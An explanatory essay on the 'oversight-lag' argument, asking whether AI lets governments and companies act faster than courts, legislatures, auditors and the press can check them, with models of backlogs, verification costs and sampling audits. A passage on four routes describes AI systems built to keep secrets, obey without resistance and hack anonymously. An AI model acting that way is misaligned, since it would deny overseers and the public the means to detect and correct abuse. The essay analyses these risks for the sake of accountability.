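# The oversight-lag argument: do governments and companies that use AI outpace the bodies that check them?

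## What the argument claims and how checks on power work

The oversight-lag argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) widens the gap in speed between those who hold power and the bodies that check them. In most constitutional states, a government can act quickly, and courts, legislatures, auditors and journalists examine what it did, usually afterwards and more slowly. Courts and regulators check companies in a similar way. With generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images on request, including the language models behind chatbots and agents), the argument goes, a ministry or firm can draft, decide and litigate faster than before, while the bodies that check it work at about their old pace. Legal scholars have developed the argument mostly with the American presidency in mind, as in Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, but its logic applies to any country and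 to companies.

Here, an *actor* is the government executive or company under scrutiny. An *overseer* is a body whose job is to check others, such as a court, a legislature or an audit office. *Oversight lag* is the time between an action and an effective check on it.

### The three premises

In its plainest form the argument has three premises:

1. AI speeds up actors.
2. AI speeds up overseers less than it speeds up actors.
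3. A late check is a weaker check.

If all three claims are true, AI weakens the checks on whoever uses it. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and evidence against one may not count against the other two.

Premise 1 depends on actors really using the technology. An agency that buys a capable system but sends its output through the same committees and sign-offs may act no faster than before. This is institutional inertia, the slowness of organisations to adopt new tools and change how they work. Scholars writing in Lawfare concede that government adoption of software is "famously slow and clumsy", and the essay *The AI Adoption Gap* describes the US federal government as falling behind the private sector. The premise could therefore be true of companies but false of the ministry that regulates them.

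Premise 2 is a comparison, so overseers can get faster and still fall further behind. Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions a day and a court needs 100 days to stop a bad policy. The agency will have made 10,000 decisions by then. If AI lets the agency make 1,000 decisions a day and the court act in 50 days, the lag halves, but the agency makes 50,000 decisions before the court stops it. The premise fails only if overseers speed up in proportion. This might happen if legislators use AI to extend their own offices' capacity, which Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says could strengthen their role in government. Equal access, the proposal to give overseers AI as capable as the AI of those they check, is an attempt to make premise 2 false. Earlier technology has helped overseers to some extent. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional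 Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of the US Congress and their staff, credits networked computing and the internet with giving Congress and the public far more data about what the government does.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the actor did. A court can order an agency to repay a wrongly withheld sum two years later, with interest, and the claimant may end up more or less whole, but no court can undo the demolition of a house. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, worries about irreversible actions that AI systems complete before any overseer can engage. A late check may still deter misconduct if officials expect to be exposed eventually. It can also take the form of a batch remedy, meaning one ruling or law that undoes many actions at once, which may reach thousands of people whom case-by-case review would have missed.

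### Who checks, and when

An action must pass a *prior check* before it takes effect, while a *later check* can only respond afterwards. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), the founding standard of the international organisation of national audit offices, distinguishes the two as "pre-audit" and "post-audit". Pre-audit can prevent damage, but it creates excessive work and blurs responsibility, presumably because an auditor who has approved a payment shares the blame for it. Post-audit shows who was accountable, and it may lead to compensation and discourage a repeat. The declaration requires every national audit office to carry out post-audit and leaves pre-audit to each country's circumstances.

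Courts mostly check actions after they happen, though search warrants are a familiar exception. They cannot go looking for misconduct, since somebody with a grievance has to sue. A court can then declare an action void and order the actor to reverse it, which few other overseers can do. Because cases take months or years, courts can also grant *interim relief*, an order that suspends the action until the court decides the case. How easily a claimant gets this varies between countries. In the United States, the claimant has to ask for it and generally has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award could not put right. The agency can carry on until the court grants it. In Germany, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO)* explains, filing a legal challenge to an administrative act generally suspends the act automatically, unless a law or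 an order lifts the suspension.

Legislatures can check the executive both before and after it acts. Their strongest prior check is control over spending. The US Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and Congress can bar an agency from spending on a particular purpose. American agencies must also submit new rules to Congress before the rules take effect, and a "major" rule generally has to wait at least 60 days. That wait is a weaker check than it looks, because striking down the rule requires both houses to pass a resolution and the president to sign it, or Congress to override a veto. After the executive acts, legislators can hold hearings, subpoena documents and change the law.

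Audit offices examine whether a government spent money lawfully and got results for it. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and can sue an agency that withholds records. INTOSAI, the international organization of national audit offices, expects auditors to work from samples, because an audit can rarely cover everything. Auditors still see a great deal, but they have little power to compel action. Unless an audit office can issue enforceable judgments, it must take its findings to another authority and press for action there.

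Inspectors general are watchdogs inside the American executive branch, with offices in more than 70 federal bodies. They can read their agency's files and subpoena documents. When they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they must report it at once to the agency's head, who then has seven days to pass the report to Congress. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, inspectors general have no authority to correct anything themselves.

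The press has no legal powers over the actor, but it can find things out and make them hard to ignore, which often prompts the other overseers to act. Companies face most of these bodies too, along with regulators. Some regulators hold strong prior checks. A drug maker, for instance, needs approval before it can sell a new medicine.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Checks differ in how the overseer learns that there is something to check, as well as in whether they come before or after an action. The standard terms for this difference come from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In *police patrol* oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to catch and discourage violations, as in the annual budget hearings. In *fire alarm* oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens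 and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it steps in when somebody raises the alarm. For example, Congress investigated and passed a law after CNN and an inspector general reported in 2014 that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals.

The two methods produce different delays. Patrols find problems on a schedule. GAO typically updates its list of high-risk government programmes every two years, and budget hearings happen once a year. An alarm can go off the day after a problem occurs, or never. Patrols are also expensive because the overseer pays for every inspection, while alarms cost it almost nothing until they go off. If the actor does more, a fixed number of inspectors will see a smaller share of its activity.

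Fire alarms have their own weaknesses, which Cameron and Gordon (2021) set out in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, a review of the theory. They call the people who raise alarms "sentinels". Sentinels have their own interests, so someone who is wrongly refused a benefit will complain, but someone who is wrongly granted one will keep quiet, and that error stays hidden unless a patrol finds it. Overseers also learn to ignore a sentinel who complains about everything. And an alarm has to be easy to verify, or the accused can dismiss it as fake. Where these conditions hold, the prospect of an alarm may be enough to make officials follow the rules, which is one reason why a check that comes later need not be weak.

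Checks that rely on complaints also need outsiders who are paying attention. Seifter (2018), a legal scholar who studied American state governments, found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, with fewer watchdog groups following them and a shrinking state press. The same formal complaint system can therefore work in one place and fail in another.

### Five dates

Five dates divide up the time a check takes, so that readers can see which part was slow. The table applies them to an invented benefits agency. The agency uses an AI system to recheck 12,000 housing-benefit files and then, relying on a faulty income figure, stops all 12,000 payments on one day.

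| Date | Meaning | In the example | Days since the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | The actor's decision takes effect | 1 March 2027: the payments stop | 0 |
| Discovery | An overseer, or someone able to complain to one, learns what is wrong | 12 April 2027: a legal-aid charity spots the same error in a dozen letters | 42 |
| Interim relief | A court suspends the action until it decides the case | 10 May 2027: a judge orders the agency to resume payments for now | 70 |
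| Final decision | The overseer rules or reports | 15 November 2027: the court finds the stoppage unlawful | 259 |
| Actual remedy | The people affected get back what they lost | 31 January 2028: the last household receives its arrears | 336 |

The oversight lag is the time from the action to the first date on which something actually stops or reverses the harm. Here it is 70 days, but it would have been 336 if the judge had refused interim relief and the agency had waited until the end of January to pay anyone. Neither figure is a good measure of the harm to a household that lost its flat in April.

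The example also shows how AI can make a lag matter more without lengthening it. If human caseworkers had made the same mistake in 100 files per working day, they would have stopped about 5,000 payments by 10 May, most of them for much less than the full 70 days. That comes to roughly 180,000 household-days without support, compared with 840,000 over the same 70-day lag when the agency stops every payment at once.

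An audit office's final decision is a report, and a legislature's is a new law. Only courts grant interim relief. A prior check that works has no lag, because it happens before the action, but it delays the actor.

Some of the dates may never arrive, and a recent American case that did not involve AI shows how. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a written rationale before removing certain inspectors general, which is a modest prior check. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them, and eight sued the next month over the missing notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Discovery was immediate, since the people dismissed knew at once. In September Judge Ana Reyes found that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight, as Spector reported for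 Reuters. She ruled that they had not shown irreparable harm and that the president could lawfully remove them again after 30 days anyway. Melasi and Abufarha (2025) add in their case summary, *Storch v. Hegseth*, that she put off the question of other remedies until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to dismiss officials. The plaintiffs therefore still had no remedy eight months after the dismissals.

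### Slowness, volume and opacity

People who worry that overseers cannot keep up with AI may mean any of three things, which are easily confused. The example of the invented benefits agency helps distinguish them.

*Slowness* is how long one check takes, even when the overseer has nothing else to do. In the example, the judge's interim order came four weeks after the charity's discovery. Reading and drafting took up part of that time, which better tools might shorten. The agency also needed time to reply, and the judge needed time to hear both sides. Some of this is a *non-delegable step*, one that law or legitimacy requires a human to take.

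*Volume* is the number of checks waiting. If each of the 12,000 households appeals separately to a tribunal that can hear 50 cases a day, the last hearing comes after 240 working days, even if each hearing is quick. Actors other than governments can also overload a check, and with things other than decisions. *AI at the Brink* (Carvão, Ancheva and Atir, 2025) describes a hypothetical 2028 in which AI legal agents paralyse the courts with appeals and counterappeals. More judges would reduce the backlog, as would a batch remedy that turned the 12,000 appeals into a single case. Neither would do much for a court that is slow because of its notice periods.

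*Opacity* is the inability to understand what the actor did. A tribunal with only one case and a free year may still fail to learn where the wrong income figure came from, because the agency cannot explain its own system or will not disclose it. Rozenshtein calls the extreme version a "double black box", in which an AI system that its designers cannot fully explain is used inside a national security programme that the law keeps secret. Extra time and staff do not solve either problem, but access to records or informed outsiders might. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) rejected the idea that non-experts must approve whatever experts put in front of them, since legislators can draw on other sources of expert advice. For AI, such an adviser would still have to understand the system and be free to talk about it.

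## Theory: why AI might favour executives over those who check them

Some oversight lag is deliberate. Long before computers existed, constitutional writers expected executives to outpace the bodies around them, and some wanted them to. In *The Federalist 70*, a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, Hamilton (1788) argued for a single president instead of a pair of magistrates or a president tied to a council. "Decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one person, he wrote, and they fade as the number of people grows. In a legislature, however, he thought a quick decision was "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement makes members think and restrains the majority.

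Hamilton also thought that a single executive was easier to check. In New York the governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and when they made a scandalous choice, each blamed the other. One person acting alone, he wrote, would be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected". Modern writers on AI tend to repeat his point about energy and omit this one, though it may matter more, because an official who can blame an AI system's recommendation has much the same excuse as a governor who could blame his council.

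### The advantage of moving first

Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, offer an explanation for why Congress and the courts so seldom reverse what a president does alone. A president can sign an executive order immediately, and others can respond only afterward. To undo it, Congress has to pass a law through committees and both houses, and the president can veto the result. When they wrote, Congress had overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes. Its members also answer to their own districts. All of them would benefit from a stronger Congress, so each has a reason to leave defending it to others.

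They illustrate the value of moving first with a simple model, which places policy on a line from 0 to 100. In this example, with invented numbers, the median member of Congress wants 40, the president wants 90, and current law is at 20. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members, and the member whose vote completes the two-thirds wants 60. If the president can only sign or veto bills, Congress passes a law at 40 and he signs it, because he prefers 40 to 20. If he can act alone, he moves policy to 60. Congress would like to lower it, but the members at 60 and above would uphold his veto. He can't safely go further, because if he tried 70, Congress could pass a law at 51, which the member at 60 would prefer, and override his veto.

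The president gains 20 points by moving first, however long the order takes to draft. An AI system that drafts it in an hour therefore doesn't change the outcome of that dispute. AI matters more if it lets a president start many more disputes than Congress has time for. Moe and Howell think their model understates presidential power because it leaves out the effort of assembling a majority from hundreds of members. AI might reduce some of that effort, though it can't remove a veto. Congress could also make assembling a majority easier by changing its procedures. Bhagwat (2025), in *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, proposes expert advisory agencies that would write bipartisan bills for fast-track votes.

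Presidents have limits in this theory too. They need Congress to fund anything expensive, so congressional inaction works against them there. Moe and Howell considered the courts a bigger threat to presidents than Congress, since nine justices can act together, but still expected judges to side with presidents most of the time, because presidents choose the judges and judges rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. A successor can also easily undo what a president does alone. Marquette Law School's *2026 Hallows Lecture* (2026) calls executive orders "inherently impermanent".

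In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, Scheuerman (2002) argued that technology and commerce keep accelerating, so more and more situations seem to call for a quick response. Because executives are the institution best equipped to respond quickly, he argued, power drifts towards them, especially in foreign policy and economic crises. He presented this as a suspicion that only systematic empirical research could confirm. He also doubted that executives are as quick as the argument assumes, because a modern executive is a collection of competing departments rather than Hamilton's "one man", and even dictatorships can be slow at simple things. He added that modern communications let large numbers of people exchange views quickly, so public deliberation need not be as slow as it was in 1788.

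### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

In 2002, the point about competing departments was a serious problem for the theory. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove that problem. His October 2025 lecture describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. He says the first four extend what a president can do, and the fifth increases control over how the executive branch does it. Speed matters mainly in the first and fourth.

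| Mechanism | What AI would add | Speed, reach or control | What it relies on in American law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency powers | AI-enabled attacks make emergencies near-permanent, and the president acts before Congress can | Reach, and some speed | Broad emergency statutes and deferential courts |
| Perfect enforcement | Software finds every violation, so agencies need not choose among cases | Reach | The president's duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed" |
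| Information dominance | Cheap, personalised government messages drown out hearings and rulings | Reach | The doctrine that free-speech law does not limit the government's own speech |
| National security black box | Secret systems act within seconds, for reasons nobody can explain | Speed, made worse by opacity | Classification and the state secrets privilege |
| Cognitive proxy | A model of the president's preferences guides decisions throughout the bureaucracy | Control | The theory that all executive power belongs to the president |

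The first three need political help as well as technology. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies, so AI would give presidents new grounds for powers they already use. Perfect enforcement is a newer worry. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies every visa overstay and starts proceedings against each person. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would be more severe than legislators intended. But detecting overstays would cost little compared with hearings and detention, which need staff that Congress must fund. Information dominance would damage fire alarm oversight, which depends on warnings reaching people, but Rozenshtein's scenario requires social media companies to agree to bury news of hearings and rulings.

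### National security at machine speed

Rozenshtein illustrates the fourth mechanism with a hypothetical scenario. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military AI probes the control systems of the electrical grid on the US east coast. American military software detects the probe 30 milliseconds later and chooses a counterattack in less than a second. Three minutes after the probe, it has disabled foreign air defences and disrupted communications. A duty officer learns of the operation at 3:51. The president hears about it over breakfast at 7:30, and congressional leaders find out later that day, when CNN breaks the story.

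This hardly seems a victory for the president over Congress, since neither had any say that night. Power lay with whoever had written, perhaps months earlier, the standing authorisation that let the software act. Congress could not have voted in four minutes, or even in the four hours that humans would have needed to run the operation. AI removes a check closer to the action, because officers and lawyers would once have handled the decision before it was carried out, and some of them might have objected.

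Later checks on a system like this are nearly useless, so it has to be checked when the executive writes the authorisation. There is time to do so then, but the double black box makes this difficult. Legislators may never see the authorisation, and those who read it may still be unable to predict how the software will apply it.

### The cognitive proxy

Rozenshtein calls the fifth mechanism the most dramatic, and he thinks it would strengthen the other four. It addresses an old complaint that presidents' orders are not carried out. President Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general about to succeed him, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". One person cannot follow what nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies are doing. Some of them stall, and others don't know what the president wants.

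The law has moved towards presidential control. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss without cause a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that it likely ends similar protections at other commissions that sue, make binding rules and decide claims. But on the same day the Court ruled narrowly for a Federal Reserve official, because the administration had not let her argue her case before firing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Scholars disagree about how much the underlying theory of a "unitary executive" adds to presidential power. The law professor Saikrishna Prakash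 thinks that, properly understood, it "has little bark or bite", a view that Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) calls "nuts".

A president who can fire commissioners still may not know what a permit officer in a regional office is doing. Rozenshtein's proxy would help with that. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving recent ones more weight. Officials would consult it before acting, and it could check every memo against the president's priorities. It could also produce a presidential "opinion" on matters the president has never considered, such as a rule on organic food labels. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct it.

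At lower levels of the executive branch, the model could decide cases itself. Rozenshtein estimates that perhaps 99 percent of the branch's actions are individual decisions on matters such as benefits, immigration and import fees. Tuning an asylum-scoring model would let the White House change thousands of outcomes without a new law or even a public order. Officials sometimes refuse or stall, so replacing them with a model would weaken a check inside the executive, though experiments are needed to test whether machines would refuse less often.

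In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation recorded in December 2025, the law professor Jack Goldsmith put a series of doubts to Rozenshtein, starting with what the model would learn. He raised a US attack on a boat that September in which a commander ordered a second strike. President Trump said afterwards that he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it himself, as long as it caused him no trouble, and conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. If an informed observer's guess contradicts the president's public statement, it is unclear which answer the developers should train the model to give. Rozenshtein replied that the model would be most useful on obscure matters, where nobody close to the president is paying attention.

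Goldsmith also pointed out that presidents learn from arguments between departments, and that they would lose this by relying on a model of what they already think. He suggested that a sensible president might prefer to train the system on the views of a trusted defence secretary or a lower-level expert. Rozenshtein agreed that there might be several such systems at different levels, and both men thought this would still strengthen presidential control. Rozenshtein answered the objection that AI systems may not do what their users intend by saying that they only need to follow the president's wishes more closely than human officials do.

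Goldsmith was also "very skeptical" that the US government could build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted the point for the full version but argued that even "a 10 percent more powerful executive" would matter a great deal. This smaller claim is easier to believe, but it is mostly about control, and a president with firmer control of the agencies does not necessarily act faster.

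DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein has the flow of information the wrong way round. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he argues that the larger gain in power would come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office. He sketches a hub that the president would talk to, connected to separate AI agents for each department or for tasks such as legal analysis. Keeping the agents apart would stop one agent's invented facts from spreading to the rest and make it easier to trace which agent did what.

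This version has more to do with oversight lag, because it would help the president decide quickly and would add to the executive's superior information, which Moe and Howell already thought an enormous advantage. Few of the government's current AI rules would restrain it, since most come from executive orders or agency directives that the president need not follow. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and records law would still apply. Congress could make funding conditional on the model keeping a log of its prompts and outputs. The log might give a later investigator a better record than most presidential meetings leave, unless the president withheld it under executive privilege. DiNapoli's claim that the model is inevitable is weaker. He reasons that company chiefs and the president's own subordinates already use AI, which shows that a president might want such a model but not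 that it would work.

### Four routes around a check

In Lawfare in May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter proposed the broader hypothesis that further advances in AI will probably strengthen the executive at the expense of the legislature and courts unless governments adopt specific countermeasures. They call AI a "centralizing technology" because a government can control data centres and the files that contain a trained model far more easily than it can control the skills of millions of people. The executive is better placed to use that control because it is more unified than Congress, and it has more tasks to give AI.

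They describe four routes by which this could weaken existing checks, and each affects a different stage in the life of a check.

- **Less resistance to orders.** Human officials have consciences and careers, and a later government may prosecute them. AI systems will have none of these reasons to refuse unless somebody builds in a substitute. This removes an informal prior check.
- **Less exposure of scandals.** The public learned of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and of the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, because insiders spoke up. A government would design its AI systems to keep secrets, so discovery would come later or never.
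- **Action too quick to enjoin.** If an agency finishes before a judge can suspend the action, interim relief is worthless, and the people affected have to seek compensation afterwards, which is hard to win from the federal government.
- **Obscured attribution.** An AI agent can act online without showing whom it works for. If it hacks a politician's email, the victim may discover the harm at once and still have nobody to sue.

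Only the third route is about speed, and it applies to actions that an agency can complete by computer, such as cancelling payments or sending out data. Courts can also act quickly. *Who Controls Constitutional Time?* describes how the Supreme Court used an emergency order in 2016 to suspend the Clean Power Plan, a major climate policy of the Obama administration. Fast court action can also help the executive. In the *Slaughter* case, a district court held that the dismissed commissioner could resume her duties, and the Supreme Court suspended that ruling while it considered the case (Mayer Brown, 2026).

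The other three routes depend on how developers build the systems and who gives them instructions. A company that sells AI to the government can refuse to allow some uses. The Lawfare essay includes attempts to coerce companies into removing such safeguards in its list of current strains on American checks. It also raises the question of whether developers could design government AI to report abuses to Congress automatically, and the legal scholar Caputo argues that AI can make government easier to oversee. Secrecy and obedience are therefore likely defaults, but a legislature with enough votes could require developers to change them.

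O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter also concede that the most advanced AI has "yet to fundamentally transform" how the executive branch works, so their argument was still a forecast as of May 2026. They are unsure whether to blame the technology, bureaucratic inertia or something else for the delay.

### Companies

Much of the reasoning about unity and information applies to a company, where a chief executive really can command the whole organisation. Companies also face fewer obstacles to adopting AI. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said AI advice would lead them to override a decision they had already planned, and 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. Those figures measure only willingness, and SAP sells business software, but a chief executive seems likely to have a cognitive proxy before a president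 does.

The first-mover argument is much weaker for companies. Moe and Howell compare presidents with corporate managers, who also know more than the people supervising them, and find that presidents are far better protected. Owners can fire a manager and redefine the job, whereas Congress has to work with a president who is its equal. A company also can't veto a law or appoint the judges who hear its cases. Investors can punish it within minutes by selling its shares, but only for what they know about.

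A company can still act before a regulator has time to respond, for instance by changing millions of customers' terms overnight. *Slaughter* also matters here because the FTC oversees companies and the president can now remove its members at will, so a firm's standing with the White House may affect how closely the FTC examines it.

### Parliamentary systems

If the executive has no veto, moving first on the line from 0 to 100 is worth very little in theory. When a prime minister moves policy to 60 by decree, the majority in parliament can return it to 40 with an ordinary law, and it can also remove the prime minister. But the government usually leads that majority, and members who would have to vote against their own party may leave the policy where it is. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* draws on Scheuerman to argue that the pressure for speed leads to rule by a few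 governing-party politicians, with parliaments and courts sidelined. A prime minister with a disciplined majority may have even less to fear from the legislature than an American president, though this has little to do with who moved first and does not apply to a minority government.

The cognitive proxy applies fairly well to other countries, because every ruler depends on subordinates who depend on other subordinates. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that somebody could write a version of his argument for China, Russia or North Korea. The proxy fits a coalition cabinet less well. Germany's constitution lets each minister run a department independently within guidelines that the chancellor sets, so no single person's preferences could properly guide the whole administration. A legal challenge in Germany also usually suspends the contested decision automatically, which weakens the third of the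 four routes, although an agency could still act before a claimant files.

Rozenshtein's accounts of perfect enforcement and information dominance rest on American readings of presidential duty and free speech, so courts in other countries might stop similar programmes on grounds that American courts would reject. The imagined 3:47 a.m. scenario hardly depends on American law and could happen in any state with automated cyber weapons and official secrecy.

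### Cause and size

These theories give reasons to expect executives to gain, but they don't quantify AI's share of the gain. Even Rozenshtein's 10 percent is an illustration, not an estimate. In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on how democracies solve problems in a high-speed society, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen makes a similar complaint about the older literature, writing that social acceleration theory "lacks causal and empirical precision".

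The cause of weaker oversight is just as hard to settle by argument. Lawfare's list of current strains includes two that did not need AI: the mass firing of inspectors general and the growing difficulty of getting preliminary injunctions (a form of interim relief) against government policies. If American checks weaken further over the next few years, that would fit the theory, but it would also fit explanations based on party loyalty or the Supreme Court's view of the presidency. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how quickly courts and auditors responded to agencies that adopted AI early and to similar agencies that did not.

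## Theory: is checking an action harder than taking it?

If AI lets an executive act more often, the effect on oversight depends partly on how much work each check takes. Some things are easier to check than to produce. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A proof that took years to find may take days to read, and software can check a proof written in a formal language even faster. Other things take longer to check. A minister can write "this site poses no risk to groundwater" in a few seconds, and a hydrologist might need months to find out whether that is true. A difference in either direction between the work of producing something and the work of checking it is a *verification asymmetry*.

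### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Government actions can be hard to check because people disagree about the standard. Nobody can calculate whether a fine is "proportionate", so two honest judges may disagree even after a long hearing. In other cases the actor holds the facts, and the overseer has to get them before it can start checking. The actor may also have made up its reasons afterwards, and then the overseer can read a sound explanation and still not know why the actor did what it did.

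Courts have a partial way around this. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains that American administrative law relies heavily on procedure because agencies usually know more about their field than the judges and legislators who check them. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is scientifically right can still make the easier check of whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. The law also requires an agency to give its true reasons, which is harder to enforce.

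AI could weaken the procedural check, since a language model can write a well-referenced justification for almost any decision, even one an official made on a whim. AI could also strengthen the check. Caputo suggests that techniques for reading a model's internal workings, or monitoring its written reasoning, might eventually reveal more about why a system acted than anyone can learn about why a human agency did. That depends on the agency keeping the records and handing them over.

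The table below is a rough sorting of common actions.

| Action | Cost of checking compared with acting | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit payment under a published formula | Low | Anyone with the inputs can redo the sum |
| Dismissal that requires 30 days' notice | Low | The notice exists or it doesn't |
| Legal brief citing past cases | Low for the citations, higher for the argument | A clerk can look up a case, but lawyers dispute what it means |
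| Company's application to sell a drug | High | The company holds the trial data, and experts must interpret them |
| Refusal of asylum | High | The facts are abroad, and the decision may turn on whether the applicant is believable |
| Contract cancelled "for poor performance" | High | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Secret cyber operation | Very high | The actor holds nearly all the evidence |

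An action's place in the table can change, because a legislature can require the actor to make its work easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers. A model can easily generate plausible text, but a reader has to reconstruct the argument to find out whether the text is reliable. The author sets out the argument once, whereas every reader who checks it has to reconstruct it again. For example, a disclosure rule might add five hours to an agency's work on each decision but save 20 courts, journalists and charities two hours each, or 40 hours in total.

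*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI in research, allows for the possibility that checking effort rises faster than the length of what is checked. If so, a 300-page justification would take more than ten times as long to check as a 30-page one, though a model can produce either in minutes.

### A backlog model

This example uses invented numbers. An agency takes 100 actions a month, and its overseer completes 100 reviews a month, so there is no backlog. Both then adopt AI. The agency now takes 500 actions a month and the overseer completes 200 reviews, so the backlog grows by 300 a month and reaches 3,600 after a year. If the overseer takes cases in order, an action from the last day of that year will wait 18 months for its review. An annual report that counted only completed reviews would show that the overseer had doubled its output, but would not show this delay.

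Even a small gap between the number of actions and the number of reviews creates a backlog that keeps growing. At 110 actions and 105 reviews a month, the backlog reaches 60 after a year.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a model of how AI affects jobs, separates the checks that software can do alone from those that need a person. If software can check a fifth of the output and people have time for half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With those proportions, software in the example would check 100 of the 500 actions and people would review 200 of the other 400, so the backlog would grow by 200 a month instead of 300. The paper also cautions that a low checked share does not show that the unchecked output is bad. Most of the 3,600 actions waiting for review may be lawful.

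Who suffers from a backlog depends on whether the check comes before or after the action. According to *NOVA*, if verification takes far more resources than generation, the pace of discovery depends mainly on how much the verifiers can process. The same is true of checks that come before an action. If 3,600 drug applications are waiting for a regulator, companies cannot yet sell those drugs, and submitting applications faster only lengthens the queue. If the check comes afterward, the 3,600 actions are already in force, and the people affected by them have to wait for a review.

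Companies stuck in a queue have a strong incentive to lobby for its removal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that computing power drives down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because experts are scarce and the consequences take time to appear. The paper predicts that firms will respond by deploying systems whose work nobody has verified. This prediction is based on firms' incentives and assumes that nobody forces them to stop, which a drug regulator can do.

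The same pressure exists inside a government office, where officials check work before it leaves the building. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task, giving it to AI and checking the result, and giving it to AI without checking. Small changes in ability can move the worker abruptly from one choice to another. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches every error, and each error that gets through causes the official the equivalent of 200 minutes of trouble. If the AI is wrong in 6 percent of cases, a check prevents 12 minutes of trouble on average and is worth doing. If the AI improves and is wrong in only 4 percent, a check prevents only eight minutes of trouble, so the official stops checking. The share of work that leaves the office with errors then rises from zero to 4 percent, and the outside overseer has to find them.

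### The part that AI cannot shorten

Whether an overseer can double its speed depends on how much of its time goes on non-delegable steps. Engineers use a simple formula for this, called Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computers with several processors in 1967. If a share *s* of the time cannot shrink, and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, then

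speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*s*. If a court case lasts 100 days and 60 of them go to hearings, notice periods and the judge's deliberation, then *s* = 0.6 and the limit is about 1.7 times. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the case still takes 64 days. An agency decision that also takes 100 days but needs only ten days of human judgment has *s* = 0.1 and a limit of ten times. The same AI cuts that decision to 19 days, so the agency becomes more than five times faster and the court only about one and a half times faster. The speed-ups that researchers measure on single legal tasks affect *k* but provide little evidence about *s*.

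The two values of *s* are guesses, and the argument is sensitive to them. An agency that must publish a draft rule, wait for public comments and answer them may have an *s* as high as a court's. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a further reason why actors cannot speed up without limit. Even if software could check every output perfectly, somebody would still have to specify what the output should be, and this effort grows in proportion to the amount of new work. A cabinet would still have to decide for itself what it wants from a pension reform, even if AI could draft the bill well. Routine decisions need far less specification, so AI can multiply them most easily.

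Amdahl's law limits how quickly one case can finish, but not how many cases a court can handle. If most of the 60 days are notice periods, the judge can hear other cases in the meantime. AI that shortens the judge's reading time might let the court decide twice as many cases a month, though each still takes at least 60 days.

### Checking a few instead of all

The backlog model assumes that every action needs its own review, but auditors long ago stopped working that way. If 5 percent of an agency's actions are unlawful, the chance that 60 random checks all miss them is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 percent, so the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Sixty checks work about as well on a million decisions as on 10,000, so acting a hundred times faster doesn't help an agency evade this kind of audit. In the backlog example, the overseer could use 60 of its 200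 monthly reviews for a random sample and keep 140 for complaints.

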